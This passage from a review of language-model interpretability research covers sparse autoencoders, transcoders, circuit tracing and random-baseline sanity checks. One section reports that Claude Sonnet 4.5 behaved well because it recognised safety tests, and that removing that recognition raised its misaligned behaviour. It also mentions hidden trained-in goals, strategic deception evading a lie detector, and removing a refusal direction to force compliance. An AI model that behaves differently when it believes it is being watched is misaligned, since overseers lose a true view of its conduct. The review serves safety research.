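| Subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
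| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Count words | 0.914 | not tested |

SAE features did poorly at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Using labelled examples to choose the features improved detection a lot, but they still did hardly better than counting words, and steering did not improve. A feature can be a reliable sign of a concept without making the model write about it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the features' labels contributed to the poor results. A language model had written the labels, and such labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

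Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They used the tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. They looked for features that were active on many tokens in posts with a given tag and on few in other posts, and kept only the best matches. In several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

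This was an easier test than AxBench in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen could choose topics for which they had found good features. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the earlier concepts. But easier topics don't seem to explain all of the improvement. On the rating for use of the concept, the gap between features and prompting nearly closed, but it stayed wide for a random sample of features with the automatic labels.

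Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a form of "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it in products. They think it is more useful in research, where changing a feature and observing the effect can confirm that the feature's label is right. A prompt could have produced the same reply, but that matters little for this purpose.

### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

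By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had made usefulness the basis of its research programme. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a long-term safety goal and then a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded that July.

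The team's main example concerns Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's safety tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better, so the researchers could make the tests more informative without a detailed account of the model.

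A Google DeepMind team regrets spending much of 2024 improving the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. The team found it hard to say what a lower but still substantial error meant, or how low the error needed to be. It still recommends SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them to find that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place, and to uncover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better to build a data set for it.

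Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he argues that people have written it off too early, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match models more rigorously. His own team has trained language models with most of their weights set to zero, so that each ability depends on fewer connections. He wants to understand mechanisms partly because this makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially within ten years.

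The history of steam engines gives some support to both sides. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that working steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it. The theory went on to explain far more than engines. The two programmes differ mainly over how to judge ambitious research. Google DeepMind doesn't ask ambitious researchers to stop, but it wants to judge their work by success on tasks instead of by approximation error.

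Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, defends interpretability as a whole in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Some skeptics say that interpretability never improves models, and he replies that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. He defines interpretability broadly, including informal studies of how models learn, so the successes he cites are little evidence about dictionaries in particular.

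Potts concedes that interpretability has not done much for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause. The work on Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to the success he was looking for, but it did not need a dictionary or an account of the mechanism.

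### Whether usefulness can stand in for truth

A method can succeed at a task without explaining the model. Prompting was the best way to steer in AxBench, but the instruction "always mention baseball" does not explain how the model represents baseball better than a direction in its activations does. Steering scores therefore don't measure how well a method explains a model. Similarly, the linear probe for harmful intent shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

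Other tasks are much harder to do without some understanding. Google DeepMind accepts as a proxy task any falsifiable prediction that follows from a hypothesis about a model. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful ones. Such a prediction answers one of Woodward's what-if questions, so a pragmatist who chooses these tasks is applying much the same test as a mechanist. The team also warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. To recognise this flaw, researchers have to care whether the detector detects lies, which its benchmark score can't establish.

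A further dispute is whether a dictionary could be useful without matching anything real. The no-miracles argument is a reason to think it couldn't. Van Fraassen replied to the original argument that the success of current scientific theories is unsurprising, because scientists have discarded the ones that failed. Similarly, a researcher who searches through thousands of features and reports only the few that steer well has guaranteed that the reported ones will work.

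Selection explains less of a result when researchers choose features for one property and find that they also have another. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags by when the features were active. They also filtered features by their likely effect on the output, but omitting this filter made only a modest difference to steering. They adjusted some settings using steering results, but held out one of the two layers and four of the forums. This is fairly good evidence that the chosen features lie along directions to which later layers respond. It doesn't show that those directions are the only correct ones, since the other methods in AxBench steer along directions they compute differently.

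The Fourier transform also succeeds because of the things people apply it to. Many physical systems, such as amplifiers at moderate volume, change the strength and timing of each wave separately, so describing a signal in waves makes the output easy to predict. The transform helped with the adding network because that network computes with waves.

But the structure that makes a dictionary useful may lie outside the network. The question-mark feature was valuable because it revealed a difference between two sets of prompts. Smith and colleagues note that researchers could find such differences with one model's dictionary, then use the corrected data with another model that has no dictionary. The feature's success reflects a real fact about the prompts, but explaining how the second model handles them would still require looking inside that model.

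## Whether a substitute with the same outputs works in the same way

Researchers who trace a large language model's computation usually train a second network to imitate parts of the first, design it so that its parts are easier to interpret, and study how those parts affect one another. Their findings about this substitute also hold for the original only if the two networks reach their outputs by the same steps, which matching outputs can't show.

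Sparse autoencoders describe only a network's states, and the operations that lead from one state to the next are not simple weighted sums, so researchers need a substitute for those operations. A transcoder is a substitute that learns to produce a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

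Olah (2025) now thinks he underestimated the change from SAEs to transcoders (*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). An SAE's features are one way to describe what an activation contains. A poor choice of features may make the computation hard to follow, but it won't mislead anyone about it. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so an account based on it can be false even when the transcoder's outputs are right.

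### Building the substitute

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and keeps its attention layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLPs process it at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Researchers at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

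The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the strengths of the features there are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

where Eₗ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. The rebuilt MLP output at layer l adds the contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

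ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Each D lists the directions in which one layer's features write to another layer. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₗ and the true MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features. An average of 235 are active per token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7%. A CLT with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model has an error of about 11.5%.

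The replacement model is the original model with the CLT substituted for every MLP. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out the words that are easiest to predict, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, errors build up from layer to layer, and a substitute that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to how the original reached its answer.

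The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also distinguishes this local model, which preserves the original MLP outputs, from the full replacement model, which uses the reconstructions uncorrected. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their original values.

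The local model matches the original exactly on its prompt because an error term makes up any difference, so the match is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose one entry of an MLP's output is 10 and the CLT gives 8. The error term is then 2, which brings the value to 10. A useless transcoder that always gave 0 would get an error term of 10 and match just as exactly. The error term stays fixed when something changes, so the local model can then diverge from the original. If a new input raises the original's value to 14 and the CLT's to 9, the local model gives 9 + 2 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve that is exact at one point and drifts away from the curve elsewhere.

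### Drawing and pruning the graph

With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's contribution to a later feature's input is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with strength 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. The later feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. In an attribution graph, the nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs, and the arrows between them are the contributions. No arrows lead into the error terms, because the method doesn't explain where they come from.

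Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They score each node by its influence on the output along every path. If feature A supplies 60% of feature B's input, and B supplies half of the output's input, the path through B gives A an influence of 0.3. They keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of about 500. Finally, they label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

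Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present their published cases as selected successes.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds of failure. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In another prompt, the user asks for malware in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as one to refuse.

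### From Dallas to Austin

In one of the successes, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin in such sentences. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin", and there are also direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

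Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before testing them. They then changed the corresponding activations in Claude itself and observed the results:

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | Features for naming a capital weaken, while Texas features hardly change |
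| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and add California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

Some of these results are less informative than they look. The graph calculates the effect of Dallas on Texas from the direction in which the Dallas features write and the direction that the Texas features read, both of which belong to the transcoder. So when researchers suppress the Dallas features and measure the Texas features with the transcoder, a direct effect of the predicted kind is, in Ameisen and colleagues' words, nearly forced. Effects beyond that first step are the real test of the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answers as their most important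 evidence.

"Sacramento" is good evidence by this standard because the original model produced it using its own later layers, and the transcoder did not control how those layers processed the new activation. If the added features had merely favoured words associated with California, "Los Angeles" would have been a likely answer. The original model appears instead to have combined information about a state with a request for its capital.

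The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the swap shows that the route through the state can outweigh any shortcut when the intervention is strong enough. It does not show how much the state contributes to the usual answer. Researchers do intervene strongly. To suppress features, they usually set them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If so, the Texas features would be one part of the original network's representation of Texas, and the rest would be in the error terms or in features that nobody included in the group.

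### The comparison with model organisms

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology. Biologists study mice or fruit flies because they are easier to work with, then draw conclusions about other species, assuming the species are similar enough. Šekrst and Geld observe that this assumption is often questioned but seldom tested, and that interpretability researchers have made the same kind of reasoning their main tool. If researchers accept a substitute because its outputs match, they can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same outputs.

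They make a partial exception for the Dallas case. The features come from the transcoder, but researchers measure the effect in the original network, so a bad substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear. They think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers are still manipulating the transcoder's features.

The comparison is useful, but interpretability differs in two ways. Mice and humans share ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to expect similar mechanisms even where nobody has checked. A transcoder is only trained to imitate the original, so there is less reason to expect its mechanisms to be similar. But interpretability researchers can make the same change to both networks and compare the results, whereas biologists often can't repeat a mouse experiment on people. Šekrst and Geld also understate the usual standard when they describe it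 as a match between outputs. Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT to match the MLP output at every layer, and they define mechanistic faithfulness by how the two models respond to changes.

### Making the same change to both models

Ameisen and colleagues made this comparison on the 18-layer model by changing a feature at one layer in both the local replacement model and the original, then comparing how later activations changed. One layer on, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. The squared error was about 40% of the squared size of the original model's change, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

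Larger dictionaries reconstructed the original network's activations better, but they matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and also made worse errors in their size. This is direct evidence that a better reconstruction score need not mean a closer match in mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the network's scaling factors fixed causes some of the error in size, but this would not obviously explain the errors in direction.

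The graphs did better at ranking effects. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first from the original network. Some of this agreement is probably automatic, for the same reason that suppressing Dallas was almost bound to weaken Texas. The result still suggests that a strong connection in the graph usually corresponds to a real effect, even if the graph is a poor guide to the effect's exact size.

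To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and adding 9 to itself would explain the 8. But suppressing the feature for a final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would give a final 2. The test supports the separation into two routes but not this explanation of the wrong digit.

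### A transcoder that memorises

Olah built a small example in which the true computation is known. The original takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each entry has two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah trained a transcoder on random lists in which each entry was either 0 or a number between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these neurons. He then repeated one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When this list made up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to it and returned all three 1s at once. The features for the first three entries stopped responding to that list.

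Unlike the original, the transcoder treats the repeated list as a special case. It does this because of the sparsity penalty, since the true method needs three active features for that list and memorising it needs only one. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether memorising features formed. Language models probably do memorise some of their training data, so memorising is a fault here only because the original did not do it.

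The two methods give the same output for the repeated list but respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose the memorising feature adds the first three entries, subtracts 2, and returns the result in all three places if it is positive. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If the first entry falls to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature by itself returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Each output of the substitute depends on all three inputs, whereas in the original it depends only on the corresponding input.

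Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. A table called the Jacobian records how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. He added a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between the two models' Jacobians:

‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the full Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, but one can estimate the penalty by comparing how the two models respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. One weakness is that a transcoder can adjust its Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also not be desirable, because in superposition the same neurons serve several properties, and the Jacobian mixes them together.

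Olah asks readers to treat all this as preliminary, and the example shows only that the problem can occur. He also says it may be limited, because an ordinary transcoder has to predict the original network's state after every layer. This leaves little room for a different method, much as two sorting programs would have little room to differ if they had to hold the same data in memory after every step.

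### A transcoder that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to compute its outputs differently from the original network, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to much later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in another small network whose computation steps are known. The network has four inputs, a to d, each with one of two values. Its first layer works out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true.

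The CLT reproduced every output perfectly, but under enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, detecting combinations of the four inputs and writing the final answer directly. The actual network calculates the answer in two steps, and its second layer needs the first layer's results.

The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of all the directions in which a feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when one early feature writes to several layers than when extra features represent the intermediate steps.

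Ameisen and colleagues chose cross-layer features partly because they shorten the graphs. When they gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged them into features at the first layer. Little is lost if the original model only repeats the same information from layer to layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the CLT's graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful if these features also strengthen each other in the original model.

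A CLT that tends to skip intermediate steps is unlikely to add a false one, so the Texas step in the Dallas graph is more credible than the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The direct connection may be a real shortcut in Claude, or it may be part of the route through Texas with the intermediate step missing.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on familiar inputs may produce different outputs on others. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model's. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study how SAEs and transcoders behave when the inputs change, for example to another language.

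They find the few directions that hold most of the activations' squared length on the new inputs, and compare them with the main directions of the dictionary. They measure the mismatch as

Δ = ‖P(new) − P(dictionary)‖

where each P is the operation that keeps only the part of an activation lying along the chosen directions. Take the simplest case, in which all the activations on familiar inputs lie along one line and the dictionary has learned that line. If the activations on new inputs lie along a line 30 degrees away, Δ is √2 × sin 30°, or about 0.71. The dictionary misses sin² 30° of their squared length, which is 25%. Lim and colleagues prove that in general the avoidable loss grows with the square of Δ, between limits that depend on how the activations are spread.

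Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then adjusts each feature's direction, without changing which features are active on a given input. It needs unlabelled examples of the new inputs but no further training. They report that it matched or outperformed full retraining on the new inputs when they removed features from several models and measured the effect.

Lim and colleagues call Δ the "faithfulness gap" and describe the directions it compares as those the model "actively uses". Both terms overstate what the mathematics shows. A direction can account for much of an activation's length but have little effect on later layers, and a dictionary that covers the right directions can still get the steps between them wrong. The proofs concern reconstruction, so evidence about causes has to come from the experiments. Lim and colleagues also warn that the same features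 can stay active but change in meaning or effect, so the old labels may not fit the repaired dictionary.

A large error on unfamiliar inputs shows that researchers can't rely on the substitute there, but not that its account of familiar inputs was false. A dictionary trained on English might correctly describe how a model handles English but lack features for Korean. Olah's memorising feature, by contrast, misrepresented how the model handled even a list that the transcoder saw constantly.

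### A result that would show a shared mechanism

Ideally, according to Ameisen and colleagues, one could accurately predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. A substitute that met this ideal would be a causal abstraction of the original. Their experiments are much coarser. They usually change several features at once, check whether the effects go in the right direction, and report the layer at which the intervention worked best.

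A convincing test would choose the feature, the layer and the size of the change in advance, and would include changes no larger than those in normal use. It would compare effects that pass through at least one further MLP of the original, because direct effects match nearly automatically. The error terms would stay at their original values, since recalculating them after the change would hide any disagreement. If the substitute then closely predicted the later activations and the answers, on both familiar and new kinds of input, its success would be hard to explain unless the two models shared the same steps.

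In the Dallas case, researchers could change "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt while holding Claude's Texas and California features at the values they had for Dallas. If the answer depends only on the state and these features capture the state fully, Claude should still say "Austin". Any shift towards "Sacramento" would mean either that Claude uses a shortcut from the city to the capital or that the features miss part of the state's representation. To distinguish between the two, researchers could look for the missing part in the error terms and hold that fixed too.

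Such agreement would hold only at the level of features. The transcoder discards the neurons that Claude's MLPs compute with, so the MLPs and the transcoder could take the same steps from city to state to capital and still do different arithmetic within each step.

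## Whether good scores appear when there is nothing to find

A high score is evidence of a discovery only if the method would probably have scored lower if there had been nothing to discover. Suppose 90% of the dictionary features from a trained network do well on some test. If 90% of the features from a network that has learned nothing also do well, the result is no reason to think that training produced the features. Researchers have therefore run dictionary methods on networks with random weights, and have replaced parts of the dictionaries with random numbers.

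*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the state of interpretability research to an episode in brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 100 will pass.

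### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before any training
- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the average and spread of each table of weights
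- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that tokens start from

They also ran a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random embedding each time a token appeared, so "cat" never started from the same numbers twice.

To score the features, a language model labelled 100 of them per SAE. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged from the label whether those tokens had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE's reconstructions.

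The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on one token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features stand for more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. A label such as "the word 'Tuesday'" is easy to write and easy to check, which would explain the good scores.

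High entropy alone does not show that features are good either, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. But label quality and entropy together separate the cases. Features from the random networks had good labels and low entropy, those from the noise control had poor labels and high entropy, and only those from the later layers of the trained models tended to have both good labels and high entropy.

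Defenders of SAEs can reply that a random network still carries information about its input. It gives every "Tuesday" the same embedding, and its random layers may preserve much of the pattern in the text, so an SAE that finds a Tuesday feature has found something real. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might be interpreting this simple computation faithfully. They also consider whether random layers make activations sparser than the input, and they leave open which explanation is right. An earlier version of their paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", whereas the current title is about the metrics.

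The noise control supports this reply. It is the closest thing in the experiment to a dead salmon, because it removes the consistent link between tokens and activations, and its label scores fell to about chance. So the scores do reflect structure, but they don't show whether that structure came from the text or from training. This matters when we want to explain an ability the model has learned, because a Tuesday feature in a trained model may have nothing to do with that ability.

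Another reply is that some scores do separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated them for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew, so the earlier result is weak evidence about large models. They also mention that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones, but they doubt that this carries over to language, where many concepts are rare and tied to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

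### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the trained network alone and randomises part of the dictionary instead. The main experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with further tests on another of its layers and on Meta's Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions that rebuild the activation stay at random values, while the encoder learns when to use them.
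- **Frozen encoder.** Each feature responds to a random direction. Training adjusts only the threshold at which it becomes active and the directions that rebuild the activation.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The rebuilding directions start at random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Besides variance explained, the researchers measured how well the single best feature could sort texts by a concept such as sentiment. They also tested editing, for example by transferring feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. These are the results for one type of SAE on the main Gemma layer, with about 160 features active per token:

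| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sorting texts with one feature (0.5 is chance) | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On a label test similar to the one Heap and colleagues used, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The paper concludes that random baselines match trained SAEs, but this conclusion depends on picking the best baseline for each score, and most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen decoder.

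That decoder is much less random than its name suggests. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The researchers calculate that a given true feature has a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This rules out learning the feature's exact direction, but a similarity of 0.6 is about 30 times the typical value for two random directions. When the researchers raised the required similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, variance explained fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681.

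The frozen decoder is a weak baseline for the label and sorting tests. Both depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines, and this version still trains the encoder. The frozen encoder is a better control for these tests. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on the label test, so that test does distinguish a trained encoder from a random one. The sorting test distinguishes them less well. The frozen encoder beat chance by 0.138, while the fully trained SAE beat chance by 0.221, so choosing among tens of thousands of random directions could give about 60% of a trained dictionary's advantage.

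The editing scores also need a baseline. They average success at changing the intended fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and sorted texts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On that model and on the second Gemma layer, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The random dictionaries matched the trained ones there mainly because none of them could edit much. On the main Gemma layer, where the trained SAE did edit facts, the frozen decoder's margin over 0.5 was only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

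The paper's statistical tests support full training more strongly than its summary suggests. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on sorting and 20 of 30 on editing. Each condition had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is only weak evidence that the dictionaries were equally good.

The researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Their artificial data support this distinction. In one version, TopK found 43% of the true features and three other types of SAE found only 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. A poor metric doesn't make a dictionary wrong, but it leaves defenders without a score to cite in the dictionary's favour. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, since its frozen versions on Gemma also came close to the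 fully trained one.

### Directions that match but never become active

With artificial data, researchers can check a dictionary against the true features, usually by testing whether each true feature has a high cosine similarity with some dictionary direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether features that pass this check also have any causal effect. He trained a toy network to squeeze 32 properties into 8 numbers. The network dropped 10 and represented the other 22 well. He then trained two SAEs on its activations, a good one with 4 features active at a time and a poorer one with 13.

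For each of the 22 properties, Bal found the closest dictionary direction and counted the property as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.90. He then presented the property by itself, checked whether the matching dictionary feature became active, and removed that feature to see what changed in the network's output.

The good SAE recovered all 22 properties, but two of the matching features were never active when their property was present. The poorer SAE recovered 18, and three of its matching features had the same problem. These inactive matches had similarities of 0.986 or more, so raising the similarity threshold slightly would not have excluded them. Most of the other matches worked well. In the good SAE, removing a matching feature typically changed the intended output about 134 times as much as the average change in the other outputs.

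The paper's abstract gives a much more alarming figure: up to 77% of the recovered features in a degraded SAE had no causal role. This comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 closest matches were inactive, but only one of those 17 reached the 0.90 threshold. The rates are also unstable, since the poorer type of SAE recovered 11% of the properties on average in earlier runs and 82% in the later one.

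All five inactive matches in the later run have the same cause. The toy network stored some properties in pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE learned only one feature per pair. Its encoder gives only positive strengths, so the feature became active for one property and never for its opposite. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the similarity and counted the feature as a match for both. A rule that kept the sign, like the one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, would have rejected all five matches. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against ignoring the sign than against comparing directions in general.

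Bal's experiment shows that a dictionary direction can be useful for steering a network but not for detecting a property. When Bal forced a shared feature to a negative strength, the opposite property appeared in the output with little effect on the rest. But the feature cannot detect that property, because the encoder never produces a negative strength.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 against 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts that expressed it and eight that did not. He lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5 because each concept's direction was an estimate. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matching features was never active. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate of inactive matches. More suggestively, a single dictionary direction was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A researcher who looked up only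 the best match for astronomy would not have noticed that it was also the best match for seven other concepts.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, comparing it with rival hypotheses and reporting a margin of error. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure how wrong an answer is. The explanation's error is the average over those questions, many of which are about what would happen after an intervention. Because researchers can test only some of the questions on some of the inputs, they should also report how much the explanation might change with a different sample.

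The simplest rival hypothesis is that a random network would have done as well. To test it, researchers apply the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to linear probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places did better than probes on random versions in the final layers, so the test doesn't reject everything.

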